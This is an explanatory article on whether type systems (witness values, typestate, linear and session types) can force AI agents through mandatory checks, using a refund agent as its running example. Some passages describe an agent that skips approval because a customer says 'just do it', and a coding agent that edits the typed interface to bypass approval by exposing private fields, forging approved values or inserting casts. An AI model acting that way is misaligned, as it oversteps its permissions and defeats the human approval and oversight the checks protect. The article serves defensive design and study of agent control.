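# Can type systems force AI agents through mandatory verification steps?

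## What a mandatory check is, and how agents meet typed interfaces

A type system is the part of a programming language that gives every value a type, such as whole number, text or customer record, and rejects programs that use a value where its type does not fit. It mostly catches slips, such as adding a name to a price, but programmers can also use it to make a step mandatory. Suppose the function that pays out money accepts only a value of the type "approved refund", and only the approval step can produce such a value. If a program tries to pay without approval, the compiler, which turns source code into something a machine can run, reports an error and produces nothing runnable.

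AI agents now issue refunds, cancel bookings and change accounts, so they need mandatory steps as much as any other software. An agent is a large language model plus a harness, the ordinary software that gives the model its tools, receives its requests and carries them out. A type checker can check the harness, because it is a program, but not the model. How much types can force an agent to do therefore depends on what the agent submits and who controls the types.

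### One rule, written three ways

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) uses the example of a refund agent to introduce a Python library for constraining agents. The agent must verify the customer's identity, propose an amount and obtain a human's approval before it pays. Verifying identity and obtaining approval are checks, meaning verification steps that must happen before or after an action.

The rule can be a sentence in the prompt. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of language models that grade agents' behaviour, lists eight such sentences for a retailer's refund agent, among them "Confirm eligibility before moving any money." The model can still break these rules, because the payment tool is available at every turn. Sikaroudi points out that a model that leans towards helpfulness may take a customer's "just do it and stop asking" for permission, although the customer has approved nothing.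 Sikaroudi holds that almost every deployed agent framework states its rules in this way. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in 40 popular open-source agent systems, 67% of the constraints that developers placed in the prompt were requests to the model with no code behind them. Across all constraints, including those before the call and after the reply, code enforced 78%. That is more than Sikaroudi's remark suggests, although the count leaves out constraints that developers never wrote.

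The same rule as an if-statement looks like this:

```
if identity_verified(customer) && approved(refund) {
    pay(refund);
}
```

The middle line runs only when both conditions hold, however persuasive the customer is. The weakness is that `pay` accepts any refund. *Can Rust Make Unsafe AI Agent Actions Unrepresentable?*, an essay about guarding what an agent writes to its long-term memory, describes a hypothetical programmer who, six months later, calls the dangerous function without the check. The compiler reports no error because every type in the new line is correct.

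The rule can be written as types in the programming language Rust, using a set of function signatures. Each signature gives the function's name, what it accepts and, after the arrow, what it returns. `Result` marks a step that may fail.

```
fn verify(claim: Claim) -> Result<VerifiedCustomer, Refused>
fn propose(who: VerifiedCustomer, amount: Money) -> ProposedRefund
fn approve(refund: ProposedRefund) -> Result<ApprovedRefund, Refused>
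fn pay(refund: ApprovedRefund) -> Receipt
```

The bare call now produces an error because the compiler expected an `ApprovedRefund` and found a `ProposedRefund`. An `ApprovedRefund` is a witness value, which only the checking code can create, so holding one shows that the check returned success. Rust supports this through private fields. Code outside the module that defines the type cannot fill in those fields, so it has to call `approve` to get the value. Code inside the module can still build the value without the check, and the essay suggests preventing this with a private token that only the checking function issues. It traces the idea to the programmer Alexis King's slogan "parse, don't validate", which means turning a tested value into a value of a new type, whose existence records the test, instead of passing the original value on.

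### What a type checker establishes

A type checker reads a program's text without running it, works out the type of each expression, and reports any that don't match what the surrounding code requires. This happens at compile time, before the finished program deals with actual customers at run time. The if-statement does all its checking at run time. In the typed version, a person still reads the proposal and decides at run time, but the compiler establishes beforehand that no route through the program reaches `pay` without that decision. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reasons for wanting this guarantee: it holds for all inputs, not just the tested ones, and it adds no monitoring overhead while the program runs.

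All of this assumes soundness, which means that a program that passes the type checker cannot do what the types rule out. Some popular languages are unsound by design. TypeScript, Microsoft's typed extension of JavaScript, has a type named `any` for values whose type the programmer does not know or prefers not to state, and *To Type or Not to Type?* (2022) notes that using it sacrifices type safety. `any`, casts and reflection are escape hatches, features that let code do what the type checker would otherwise reject. Even in a sound language, the guarantee assumes that some trusted code is correct. For the refund agent, this includes the compiler, the libraries and the body of `approve`.

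### Before, after, and whether the check is any good

The typed interface is strongest at enforcing steps that must come before payment, such as identity and approval, because `pay` needs a value that exists only if `approve` succeeded. Other steps must come after payment. The shop may want an audit log entry for every payment, and the last of the eight rules in *trajectory-judge* requires the agent to finish by replying to the customer. A witness value can't enforce these later steps, because a program that pays and then stops has still used each of its values correctly. To enforce them, the type checker must reject programs that leave a value unused, and only some type systems do.

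Another approach for agents does not use types. *MENTOR* (2026) translates a written procedural manual into linear temporal logic, a notation for what must hold at later moments. It then checks each tool call the agent proposes and guides the agent towards the obligations it has not yet met.

A check can run at the right moment and still test the wrong thing. STORM, one of the systems that Weng and colleagues examined, prompts a model to judge whether a user's topic is appropriate and to answer "Yes." or "No." The code rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so it approves the topic when the model answers with a lower-case "no" or refuses to answer. If later steps required a witness value from that test, the compiler would guarantee that every topic had passed it, including topics the model had rejected with a lower-case "no".

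Weng and colleagues also measured how common the problem is. For each of 496 model calls, one AI agent, without seeing the code, derived the constraints that the call needed, and another extracted the constraints that the code contained. Human reviewers went over the results. Checks were present both before and after 82% of the calls, but 5.3% of the calls met every constraint they needed. The second measure is strict, because a call fails if it misses one constraint. Even so, that strictness doesn't easily explain the gap, which means that the presence of a check in the code is weak evidence of its quality.

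Sikaroudi's own gate has a mild form of the defect. It lets an airline agent change a booking once the customer's message contains "yes", "yep" or "yeah". Sikaroudi concedes that it would accept "yes, but not that one" and recommends a button instead. Handing the decision to a person shifts the difficulty to that person's judgement. The system of Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, verifies that an approval exists and uses it up, but does not check the reviewer's judgement.

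Some faulty checks can be detected from their form. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into gates on an agent's tool calls, found structural defects in 29 of 79 candidate rules for an airline and in 7 of 53 for a retailer. One typical defect was a rule that reads an argument the tool does not have. In the airline and retail domains, such a rule would have blocked the tool permanently. In a version for AgentDojo, a test suite for attacks on agents, the same mistake meant that the rule never fired and the call went through. A program can find this mismatch by comparing the rule with the tool's signature, but it would not catch a well-formed rule that sets the refund limit at ten times the intended amount.

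### The type disciplines and their origins

A typestate is a type that records what state a value is in, so that only the operations legal in that state compile. A refund in the state "proposed" can be approved but not paid. In *Typestate*, Strom and Yemini (1986) explain that an object's type determines all the operations it permits, while its typestate determines which of those it permits in a particular context. Strom's *Mechanisms for Compile-Time Enforcement of Security* (1983) had already presented typestate checking as a security feature of a systems language at IBM. That language also did not let programmers control pointers directly, because pointers allow two names for one object. If a program cancels a refund under one name, the other name's type may still show it as approved. The four Rust signatures imitate typestate by giving each state its own type.

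The imitation works only if an old value disappears once the program has used it. If the program can copy an `ApprovedRefund`, one human decision pays out twice. An affine type prevents this by allowing each value to be used at most once, while a linear type requires each value to be used exactly once. Both come from linear logic. Ordinary logic lets a proof use a premise repeatedly (contraction) or ignore it (weakening), but Girard's linear logic (1987) forbids both except where a formula carries a special mark. In *A taste of linear logic*, Wadler contrasts a theorem, which can be used any number of times, with a cake, which can be eaten only once. His 1990 paper *Linear types can change the world!* applied the idea to programming, with values that a program can neither duplicate nor destroy. Affine types allow weakening again, so a program may drop a value but not copy it.

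If the refund agent's `pay` returns a linear value, "unlogged payment", that only the audit log accepts, a program that omits the log entry fails to compile. With an affine value, the program would compile and the entry would be missing. According to lecture slides from Utrecht University, Rust's types are affine, and Haskell has had linear types since version 9 of its compiler GHC. The Rust signatures can therefore prevent a second payment, provided that `ApprovedRefund` is not copyable, but they cannot enforce logging.

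A session type sets out the order and kind of messages that two or more parties exchange. *Types for Dyadic Interaction* (Honda, 1993) started with two parties and built the types from sending, receiving, sequencing, and branching, where one side offers alternatives and the other selects one. Each type has a co-type, which describes the same conversation from the opposite end, so that one side receives where the other sends. For example, a payment service might receive an identity claim, then receive an amount, then select between a receipt and a refusal. Its client must send the claim, then the amount, and be ready for either outcome. A client that sends the amount first does not type-check. Wadler and co-authors describe session types as based on linear types, which makes sense because a client that could reuse an earlier stage of the conversation could replay an approval.

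A witness value guards only the functions that require it. If the agent's code can open its own connection to the bank, it can bypass `pay`. A capability is an unforgeable value that a program must hold to perform a given effect, such as opening that connection. Odersky and colleagues therefore require that capabilities govern every safety-relevant effect, except those the surrounding system can contain at run time.

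### Three settings for an agent

Typestate, linear types and session types assume that the type checker can read the code of the party they constrain. Whether that assumption holds for an agent depends on what the agent produces.

In some systems, the agent submits a program, and the harness type-checks it before running it. In TACIT, which Odersky and colleagues built, the agent submits code in the language Scala, and the code runs only if it compiles. The refund agent would submit a few lines that call `verify`, `propose`, `approve` and `pay`. If it left out `approve`, it would get an error message and none of the code would run. The people who build the harness write the type definitions, and the agent cannot alter them. It may declare its own type named `ApprovedRefund`, but `pay` would still require the harness's type. TACIT also compiles the agent's code in a safe subset of Scala, which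 excludes features that would let the code bypass the type checks. In this design, the compiler, library and runtime are trusted, and the cloud-hosted model is treated as a possible attacker. TACIT is meant to stop leaks of classified data, but the same arrangement would also work for imposing a sequence of checks.

In *LACUNA* (2026), the model's code fills a hole in a larger program and can invoke only the capabilities in scope there. If payment is not in scope, no code the model writes there can make a payment.

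More often, the agent emits tool calls, which are short structured messages that name a tool and its arguments, and only the harness has types. Developers again control the definitions, and the types can still rule out a branch of the harness that passes a request straight to `pay`. But they can't constrain what the model requests, because tool calls arrive after compile time. Controlling those requests requires a runtime gate, which is code that inspects each requested action while the system runs and allows or refuses it.

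Sikaroudi accepts the consequence in Concordat, which borrows the idea of typestate but applies it at run time. On each turn, Concordat offers the model only the tools that are legal in the current state, and it rejects any other call before the tool's code starts. It can examine only the protocol itself early, and it refuses, for example, a protocol in which some state has no route to a final outcome. Shivakumar and colleagues go further and prove properties of their gate in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, but their gate also decides call by call. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, separates static analysis of code or workflow graphs before execution from monitors that intercept unsafe actions.

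A coding agent can edit the codebase that contains the typed interface. If asked to speed up refunds, it might call `approve` properly, or it might instead make the private fields public, add a second function that returns an `ApprovedRefund`, change `pay` to accept a `ProposedRefund`, or insert a cast. With any of the first three changes, the program compiles without an escape hatch, so successful compilation shows only that the code agrees with the types as the agent left them. Protecting the definitions therefore requires measures outside the type system, such as write-protected files and human review of each proposed change.

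Review may not be enough. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) found that agents working in TypeScript used advanced type constructs, including ones that ignore type checks, more often than human programmers did. Projects still accepted the agents' changes at 1.8 times the human rate.

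## Formal theory: how types make a skipped check fail to compile

As long as nobody edits the type definitions, the refund rule is a claim about which programs the type checker accepts, and such claims can be proved. Programmers can encode the rule as a witness value, a typestate or a session type. The code for each is quite different, but every encoding has to stop a program from forging an approval or using one twice.

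### The refund as a witness value

The Rust module below leaves out the identity check, which would add one more type of the same kind.

```
mod refunds {
    pub struct ProposedRefund { pub customer: CustomerId, pub amount: Money }
    pub struct ApprovedRefund { refund: ProposedRefund }

    pub fn approve(r: ProposedRefund) -> Result<ApprovedRefund, Refused> {
        ask_human(&r)?;
        Ok(ApprovedRefund { refund: r })
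    }
    pub fn pay(a: ApprovedRefund) -> Receipt { /* moves the money */ }
}
```

The field `refund` in `ApprovedRefund` lacks the word `pub`, which makes it private to the module. The question mark after `ask_human` makes `approve` return early if the person refuses. A program that skips the approval gets this error:

```
error[E0308]: mismatched types
    pay(proposed)
        ^^^^^^^^ expected `ApprovedRefund`, found `ProposedRefund`
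```

*Can Rust Make Unsafe AI Agent Actions Unrepresentable?* prints the same error for code that tries to store an unchecked note in an agent's memory. A programmer who then tries to build the approved refund by hand gets a different one:

```
error[E0451]: field `refund` of struct `ApprovedRefund` is private
```

The essay also adds a type between "proposed" and "admitted". An agent's proposal may contain a claim about itself, for example that a note comes from an internal policy, and the agent should not be the one to confirm it. A separate function therefore uses evidence from outside the agent to turn the proposal into a `WitnessedWrite`, the only type accepted by the function that applies the policy. In the refund shop, "this customer is verified" is such a claim, and only the identity service should be able to turn it into a `VerifiedCustomer`.

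### The refund as a typestate

The typestate version has a single type, `Refund`, with a parameter for its state.

```
struct Refund<S> { customer: CustomerId, amount: Money, state: PhantomData<S> }

impl Refund<Proposed> {
    fn approve(self) -> Result<Refund<Approved>, Refused> { ... }
}
impl Refund<Approved> {
    fn pay(self) -> Refund<Paid> { ... }
}
```

`PhantomData` is a placeholder that takes up no memory, since the state matters only to the compiler. The method `pay` exists for approved refunds alone, so calling it on a proposed one fails:

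```
error[E0599]: no method named `pay` found for struct `Refund<Proposed>`
```

The `self` parameter means that the method takes ownership of the value. After calling `refund.approve()`, the caller no longer has the proposed refund, only the result. The fields must again be private, or a program could construct a `Refund<Approved>` directly.

NIL, the IBM language that Strom described, has typestate built in, so a variable keeps its name while its state changes from line to line. Every type comes with a finite-state grammar, which lists the states and the operations that lead from one to another. The compiler starts each variable as uninitialised and applies the grammar statement by statement. It rejects the program if an operation is not legal in the state that holds at that line, or if two branches rejoin with the same variable in different states. The second condition catches a plausible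 mistake:

```
if amount > limit { approve(refund); }
pay(refund);
```

At the last line, large refunds have the approved type but small ones still have the proposed type, so the program does not compile. To exempt small refunds, a shop has to write a function that tests the amount and returns an approved refund, and a reviewer can find the exemption there.

The same condition rejects some harmless programs. Strom gives an example that creates a message only when `x` equals 2 and later sends it only when `x` equals 2. This program can never go wrong, but the compiler rejects it because it does not analyze the value of `x`. Strom defended the rejection, arguing that a later edit that changed `x` between the two tests would be fatal and that there is always a clearer way to write such a program.

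NIL's procedure types also give the state of each parameter on entry, on normal return and on return after an exception. The compiler can then check a call to `approve` without reading the procedure's body, and it does not treat the refund as approved if the call raises an exception. Strom and Yemini described the errors this tracking finds as sequences of operations that are syntactically legal but have no defined meaning.

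Object-oriented languages make the tracking harder, because several parts of a program may hold the same object. DeLine and Fahndrich (2004), in *Typestates for objects*, identify this sharing as the main technical obstacle. They give a sound algorithm that checks each part of a program separately, handles subclasses and borrows from linear types to control which parts hold each object. They built the algorithm into a tool. *The Fugue protocol checker* (DeLine and Fähndrich, 2004) presents this tool as a way for developers to write down an interface's rules, including the order of method calls, and have them checked automatically.

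### The typing rules

A type checker accepts a program if it can build a derivation, a tree of rule applications that ends in a statement about the whole program. The statement has the form `Φ ⊢ M : T`, which means that the program `M` has type `T`, given the variables and types in the list `Φ`. Wadler (2014), in *Propositions as sessions*, sets out a small language called GV whose rules cover everything the refund example needs. In each rule the statement below the line holds if those above it do. This is the rule for applying a function:

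```
Φ ⊢ L : T ⊸ U      Ψ ⊢ M : T
─────────────────────────────   application
Φ, Ψ ⊢ L M : U
```

The arrow `⊸` marks a function that the program may call only once. The rule splits the list of variables into `Φ` for the function and `Ψ` for its argument. The two lists may not share a name, so a variable used in the argument is not available to the function. In an ordinary type system, both statements above the line would have the same list.

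Two more rules relax this, but only for some types:

```
Φ ⊢ N : U      un(T)
─────────────────────────────   weakening
Φ, x : T ⊢ N : U

Φ, x : T, x′ : T ⊢ N : U      un(T)
───────────────────────────────────   contraction
Φ, x : T ⊢ N{x/x′} : U
```

The condition `un(T)` restricts both to unlimited types, such as reusable functions, so a program can neither ignore nor reuse a variable of linear type. Wadler leaves out basic types such as numbers because they are easy to add, so `Proposed` and `Approved` can join the language as two linear types. With an unlimited `approve` that takes a `Proposed` to an `Approved`, and an unlimited `pay` that takes an `Approved` to a `Receipt`, the correct program has this derivation, if a refusal simply ends the run:

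```
r : Proposed ⊢ r : Proposed                     (variable)
r : Proposed ⊢ approve r : Approved             (application)
r : Proposed ⊢ pay (approve r) : Receipt        (application)
```

Only the application rule can introduce the expression `pay r`, and it requires `r` to have the type that `pay` accepts, which is `Approved`. The variable rule gives `r` the type it has in the list, which is `Proposed`. Weakening and contraction change the list but never the type of a variable, and no other rule converts one refund type into the other, so the program `pay r` has no derivation.

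A program can also get an `Approved` from a pair, a helper function or a message, but these only pass on a value that already exists. Because the constructor is private, that value must originally have come from a successful return from `approve`. A Rust function can declare that it returns an `ApprovedRefund` and then loop forever, and `pay(fake())` compiles if `fake` is such a function. The body of `pay` still never runs, because `fake` never returns. The types therefore ensure that the body of `pay` runs only after `approve` has returned successfully.

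### Why an approval must be single-use

None of that argument depended on linearity. Private constructors are enough to require *an* approval. Linearity determines how many payments one approval can support:

```
let a = approve r in (pay a, pay a)
```

The rule for pairs splits the list of variables in the same way as application, so `a` can go to only one half of the pair. The other half is then `pay a` with no `a` in its list, and no rule applies. Contraction would let the program type-check, but it isn't allowed for `Approved`, which is a linear type. Rust reports the equivalent mistake as error E0382, "use of moved value".

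A program could instead wrap the payment in a function that takes no argument and call that function twice. Wadler's rules also prevent this. A function is reusable only if every outside variable it mentions has an unlimited type, so a function that captures `a` can run only once.

Single use also keeps the refund from changing between the approval and the payment. In a language with ordinary references, the agent's code could propose $20, keep a reference to the proposal, wait for the approval and then set the amount to $2,000. In the Rust module, `approve` takes ownership of the proposal and stores it in a private field, so the caller can no longer change it unless one of its fields is itself a shared, mutable cell. Strom made the same choice for messages in NIL, where the sender loses access to a message on sending it. Copying every message would have taken time, and sharing messages could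 have led both sides to try to discard the same one.

This protection fails if the approval does not contain its refund. Suppose `approve` returned a bare token, and `pay` took a refund and a token. A program could propose a $20 refund, collect the token, create a new $2,000 refund, and pass the new refund and the token to `pay`. The program would use every value at most once, and it would compile.

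In the blog post *Linear Types for Agent Safety*, Roberg extends single use to quantities. An agent receives a value such as `Budget(1000)`, each operation uses up some of it, and an agent that wants to share its budget has to split it. A shop could issue a refund allowance this way. Roberg writes that such an agent "mathematically cannot" overspend. This is too strong, because the post offers no proof and the claim holds only if every operation that costs money requires the budget value.

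Two single-use values can also stand for the same thing, as when a program creates both from one refund in a database. NIL had this problem with tables, because two variables might refer to the same row. When the compiler could not tell whether they did, it inserted a check at run time. A shop that reloads approved refunds from its database needs a similar check that nobody has paid them yet.

### How the number of states grows

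The refund has few states because its steps come in a fixed order. If a shop requires ten checks in any order, a typestate has to record which subset of them a refund has passed. With *k* checks there are 2^*k* subsets, so ten checks need 1,024 states. Each outstanding check leads to another state, which makes *k* × 2^(*k*−1) transitions, or 5,120 for ten checks. If `pay` instead takes one witness value per check, it needs ten arguments.

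| Checks | States, fixed order | States, any order | Transitions, any order | Witness arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 80 | 5 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 5,120 | 10 |

A partial order on the checks can still leave many states. If identity must come first and the other nine checks may follow in any order, there are 513 states, one before the identity check and 512 after it. A session type that spells out every order separately does worse than typestate, because ten messages have 3,628,800 possible orders.

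Programmers can often avoid listing every state. In Strom's example, a message with two fields has four states once the program has allocated it: neither field filled, only the first, only the second, or both. Strom's general notation treats these as a single state with a slot for each field. Similarly, `Refund` in Rust can have one parameter per check, each either "done" or "not done". Ten checks still give 1,024 states, but programmers don't have to list them because each checking method changes only its own parameter.

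Witness arguments take less code than a typestate but guarantee less. A typestate belongs to one refund, but ten separate witnesses could come from different refunds, so a program might verify Alice and use the result to pay Bob. To prevent this, each witness must carry the refund it concerns, and either `pay` must check at run time that all ten match or another type parameter must enforce the match at compile time.

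### The refund as a session type

A session type puts the rule into a conversation. Suppose the approver's program also releases the money. In Wadler's notation, the two ends of the channel between it and the agent's program have these types:

```
Agent    =  !Proposal. &{ approve : !Order. ?Receipt. end?,   refuse : end? }
Approver =  ?Proposal. ⊕{ approve : ?Order. !Receipt. end!,   refuse : end! }
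```

An exclamation mark means "send" and a question mark "receive". The symbol `⊕` means that this end selects one of the labelled branches, and `&` that it waits for the other end to select. The two types are duals (co-types), and the messages themselves have the same types in both. These rules govern the four actions:

```
Φ ⊢ M : T      Ψ ⊢ N : !T.S
─────────────────────────────   send
Φ, Ψ ⊢ send M N : S

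Φ ⊢ M : ?T.S
─────────────────────────────   receive
Φ ⊢ receive M : T ⊗ S

Φ ⊢ M : ⊕{lᵢ : Sᵢ}
─────────────────────────────   select
Φ ⊢ select lⱼ M : Sⱼ

Φ ⊢ M : &{lᵢ : Sᵢ}      Ψ, x : Sᵢ ⊢ Nᵢ : T   for every i
─────────────────────────────────────────────────────────   case
Φ, Ψ ⊢ case M of {lᵢ : x.Nᵢ} : T
```

Each action takes the channel as it was and returns the channel as it now is, with one step fewer left in its type. Receiving returns a pair, written `⊗`, of the message and the channel. The agent's program looks like this:

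```
let c1 = send proposal c in
case c1 of {
  approve : c2. let c3 = send order c2 in
                let (receipt, c4) = receive c3 in terminate c4
  refuse  : c2. terminate c2
}
```

A program that sends the order straight after the proposal contains `send order c1`. A type checker would report a mismatch, because the send rule requires the type of `c1` to begin with `!Order`, and its type is `&{approve, refuse}`. Only the case rule applies to `c1`, and that rule requires a branch for every label, so the program must also handle a refusal. The agent's program can't select `approve` itself, because the select rule requires `⊕`. If a designer swapped `⊕` and `&`, the protocol would still be well-formed, but the agent could approve its own refunds.

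Linearity again rules out a replay, in which the program keeps `c2` and sends a second order on it. *Linear Logic Propositions as Session Types*, the journal account of this approach, explains more generally that without linearity, nothing would ensure how a session behaves after a message has passed.

However, the type does not prevent the agent's program from changing the amount after approval. If an `Order` contains an amount, the program can get approval for $20 and then order $2,000, since both messages have the right types. The simplest fix is to leave the amount out of the order, so that the approver's program pays the amount it approved. A more general fix is to let types refer to values. Toninho, Caires and Pfenning, in *Dependent Session Types via Intuitionistic Linear Type Theory*, describe session types that can express contracts on the data and require messages to carry proofs.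 Such a type could require each order to come with a proof that its amount equals the approved one.

### Adding the customer

A real refund has three parties, and two separate two-party types do not enforce a rule about all three. *Language Primitives and Type Discipline for Structured Communication-Based Programming* (Honda, Vasconcelos and Kubo, 1998) gives a program for a cash machine that talks to a user on one channel and a bank on another. When the user asks for money, the machine queries the bank. If the bank selects `success`, the machine selects `dispense` for the user, and if the bank selects `failure`, it selects `overdraft`. The program is correct, but its two types describe the two conversations separately, so a machine that dispensed cash after a `failure` would also satisfy both types.

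Multiparty session types close this hole. In the theory of Honda, Yoshida and Carbone (2008), in *Multiparty Asynchronous Session Types*, a designer writes one global type for the whole conversation and derives each party's own type from it, an operation called projection. For the refund, with money now going from the agent's program to the customer, the global type could be:

```
Customer → Agent    : claim(Claim).
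Agent    → Approver : propose(Refund).
Approver → Agent    : { approve. Agent → Customer : paid(Receipt).    end
                        refuse.  Agent → Customer : declined(Reason). end }
```

Projection onto the agent keeps every message that the agent sends or receives:

```
Customer & claim(Claim).
Approver ⊕ propose(Refund).
Approver & { approve. Customer ⊕ paid(Receipt).    end
             refuse.  Customer ⊕ declined(Reason). end }
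```

The message `paid` occurs only after the agent has received `approve`, so a program that pays after a refusal or before any answer does not have this type. Carbone, Montesi and colleagues use a similar example, the two-buyer protocol, in which a second buyer decides whether a purchase goes ahead.

Projecting onto the customer is harder, because the customer takes no part in the approver's choice. The rule in *Zooid* (2021), a language for certified multiparty programs, requires a bystander's remaining conversation to be the same in every branch. Here it is not: one branch continues with `paid` and the other with `declined`. Under that rule, known as plain merging, the refund protocol has no projection onto the customer and the checker rejects it. Hou, Yoshida and Kuhn (2024), in *Less is More Revisited*, explain the more generous alternative, full merging, which combines different incoming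 messages from the same sender into one choice:

```
Agent ⊕ claim(Claim). Agent & { paid(Receipt). end,   declined(Reason). end }
```

The customer's program sends the claim and then must handle either outcome. Full merging allows many more protocols, including most in which a refusal looks different from an approval, but its proofs turned out to be harder.

### What the theorems promise

The derivations above concern program text. Their conclusions hold for a running program only if the types stay accurate while it runs. Type preservation, also called subject reduction, is the property that a well-typed program remains well-typed after each step. Wadler proves it for CP, a calculus of communicating processes into which GV translates. For the refund, it means that whenever a run reaches `pay v`, the value `v` has type `Approved`. Honda and colleagues proved in 1998 that a well-typed program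 also never reaches a communication error, such as two programs both trying to send on a channel when one should be receiving.

Progress means that a program does not get stuck. In Wadler's version, a well-typed process can continue until it has to communicate with the outside. This follows from a correspondence between linear logic and a type system for communicating processes, which Caires and Pfenning established in *Session Types as Intuitionistic Linear Propositions* (2010). Propositions correspond to session types, proofs to processes, and the simplification of a proof to the exchange of a message. Wadler's proof of deadlock freedom relies on the fact, long known to logicians, that this simplification always succeeds. Lindley and Morris, in *A Semantics for Propositions as Sessions*, later gave a variant of GV its own step-by-step execution rules and defined deadlock for it directly.

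GV gets this guarantee by restricting what programs may do. When it connects two programs, they share exactly one channel. With two channels, an agent could wait on one for an approval while the approver waited on the other for a document, and both would wait forever, even though each conversation was well-typed. Wadler also leaves out recursion, and warns that adding it may let programs run forever. For a mandatory check, progress matters less than preservation, because a stuck refund agent issues no refund. Progress still matters to the customer and to any step that must come after payment.

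According to *Multiparty Session Types with a Bang!* (2025), session fidelity means that if the protocol's types allow a next step, the program can perform at least one of the steps they allow. It need not be able to perform all of them, so an approver's program that refuses everything is still faithful. *Generalised Multiparty Session Types with Crash-Stop Failures (Technical Report)* (2022) lists the theorem's usual conditions: there is a single session, one process plays each role, and no process loops without communicating. Without the last condition the theorem fails, because a program that calls itself forever can be well-typed and never send its next message.

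These results assume that every party has passed the type checker and that the implementation matches the calculus, so proofs about GV do not automatically apply to Rust. Proofs about the calculi can also be flawed. Hou and colleagues recount that several published proofs of subject reduction relied on a property that holds under plain merging but fails under full merging. The theorem was still correct, and they prove it using a different property, which compares each party's type with the global type and allows harmless variation. Projections like the customer's are therefore safe to use.

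The founding theory of 2008 had a more serious fault, which is that its subject reduction theorem is false. *Multiparty Asynchronous Session Types* (Tirore, Bengtson and Carbone, 2025) gives a well-typed program as a counterexample. In refund terms, an agent tells an auditor which branch it has chosen, and in one branch the agent itself then messages the payment service. Because sending does not block, the agent can send both messages at once, and the payment service may act on its message before the auditor has read the other, even though the global type puts the auditor first. The counterexample depends on parties sharing message queues, which most later theories do not allow. Tirore and colleagues added a restriction on global types that excludes it, and checked their new proof in the proof assistant Coq.

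The example matters for protocols with a mandatory check even when the queues are separate, because a global type that lists "notify the auditor" and then "pay" only fixes the order in which the agent sends the two messages. To make payment wait for the audit, the protocol must have the auditor reply and the agent receive that reply before it pays, as the refund protocol does with `approve`.

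## Formal theory: what these types cannot express or guarantee

The preservation and progress theorems apply to programs that have passed the type checker, and they cover only what the types express. If a shop builds its refund agent on them, the type checker will reject some correct programs, and ordinary types will not be able to express several rules the shop cares about, such as "somebody audits every payment".

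### Correct programs that do not compile

Imagine a perfect checker, which accepts exactly those programs that never pay an unapproved refund. Give it this program, where `p` stands for any other program:

```
run(p);
pay_without_approval(refund);
```

The payment happens only if `p` finishes. To classify the program correctly, the checker would have to work out whether `p` finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 doctoral dissertation, extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

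The University of Washington's *CSE341, Fall 2011, Lecture 18 Summary* (2011) explains that, for almost any property, no checker can always terminate, be sound and be complete, where "complete" means that it never rejects a program that would have behaved well. Designers usually give up completeness. In an example from University of Iowa lecture notes, `if T then 1 else F` always yields 1 but has no type, because the branch that never runs yields a Boolean. The equivalent for refunds would be `if true { pay(approved) } else { pay(proposed) }`.

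The same thing happens in more realistic code. Suppose one program deletes every unapproved refund from a table each evening, and a second program pays whatever is left. The second program pays only approved refunds, but it receives the rows as plain data, and `pay` accepts only an `ApprovedRefund`. The programmer can add a function to the `refunds` module that reads the approval column of each row and returns either an `ApprovedRefund` or an error. This requires a run-time test and code to handle an error that the programmer believes will never occur. The programmer can instead force the conversion in one line with an unchecked cast or unsafe code.

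Programmers want escape hatches because type checkers sometimes reject correct programs. The Washington summary describes an older view that programmers should be able to overrule a check when they know it is unnecessary, but rejects it because people are so error-prone. Rice's theorem shows that such cases must exist, but not how often they arise. The summary expresses only the hope that they are rare. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) states more firmly that the limitation does not make type systems less useful in practice. Even if such cases are rare, though, a single forced conversion before `pay` is enough to lose the guarantee that a mandatory check has run.

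### Payments that nobody audits

Rust's affine types cannot force a program to log its payments, but Rust has other features that might help. A shop could start by adding a label to the unlogged payment:

```
#[must_use]
pub struct UnloggedPayment { receipt: Receipt }

pub fn pay(a: ApprovedRefund) -> UnloggedPayment { ... }
pub fn log(p: UnloggedPayment) -> Receipt { ... }
```

A program that runs `let _payment = pay(approved);` and never writes the audit entry still compiles. The `must_use` attribute produces only a warning, and only when the program ignores the result completely. Wuyts points out in *Linearity and Control* that any use of the value satisfies `must_use`, including passing the value to a library function that discards it.

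A better attempt puts the audit into the destructor, the code that Rust runs when a value goes out of scope:

```
impl Drop for UnloggedPayment {
    fn drop(&mut self) { write_audit_entry(&self.receipt); }
}
```

Now a programmer who forgets the entry gets it automatically. But `mem::forget(payment)`, which is ordinary safe Rust, disposes of the value without running its destructor. According to *Function forget*, a page of the Rust Project's official documentation, a program can also skip destructors by calling `process::exit` or by creating a cycle of reference-counted pointers, in which each value prevents the other from being freed. The Rust Project once marked `forget` as unsafe to discourage its use, but removed the mark after deciding that the language would not guarantee that destructors run. Programmers therefore have to write each type on the assumption that its destructor may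 never run.

ANSSI's *Memory management*, part of the French cybersecurity agency's guide to secure Rust, forbids `forget`. A team can enforce that ban with a text search, but pointer cycles are much harder to search for. A change to the language would do more, and the Rust Project's *Immobile types and guaranteed destructors*, an accepted goal for 2026–2027, proposes letting a type opt out of being forgotten. One of its examples is a database transaction that might require the program to commit or roll back before cleanup. The year's plan for guaranteed destructors contains only design exploration.

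That proposal would still leave a choice between two things called linear types. *Changing the rules of Rust*, by without.boats, separates a weaker version, in which the destructor is certain to run, from a stronger one, in which the program must take the value apart explicitly. The weaker version is easier to add to Rust and would be enough for the audit entry above. It works poorly if the audit needs information that the payment does not contain, such as the name of the person on duty, because a Rust destructor takes no extra arguments. The destructor also returns nothing, so it cannot report to its caller that the audit log was full.

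The stronger version makes the program pass its `UnloggedPayment` to `log`, but this guarantee holds only for programs that finish normally. Borretti, in *Linear Types and Exceptions*, written while designing the language Austral, shows how an exception defeats it. In refund terms:

```
let p = pay(a)
let rate = exchange_rate()     // throws if the service is down
log(p, rate)
```

The program uses `p` exactly once, so it type-checks. If the exchange-rate service is down, the exception occurs after the money has gone, and the last line never runs.

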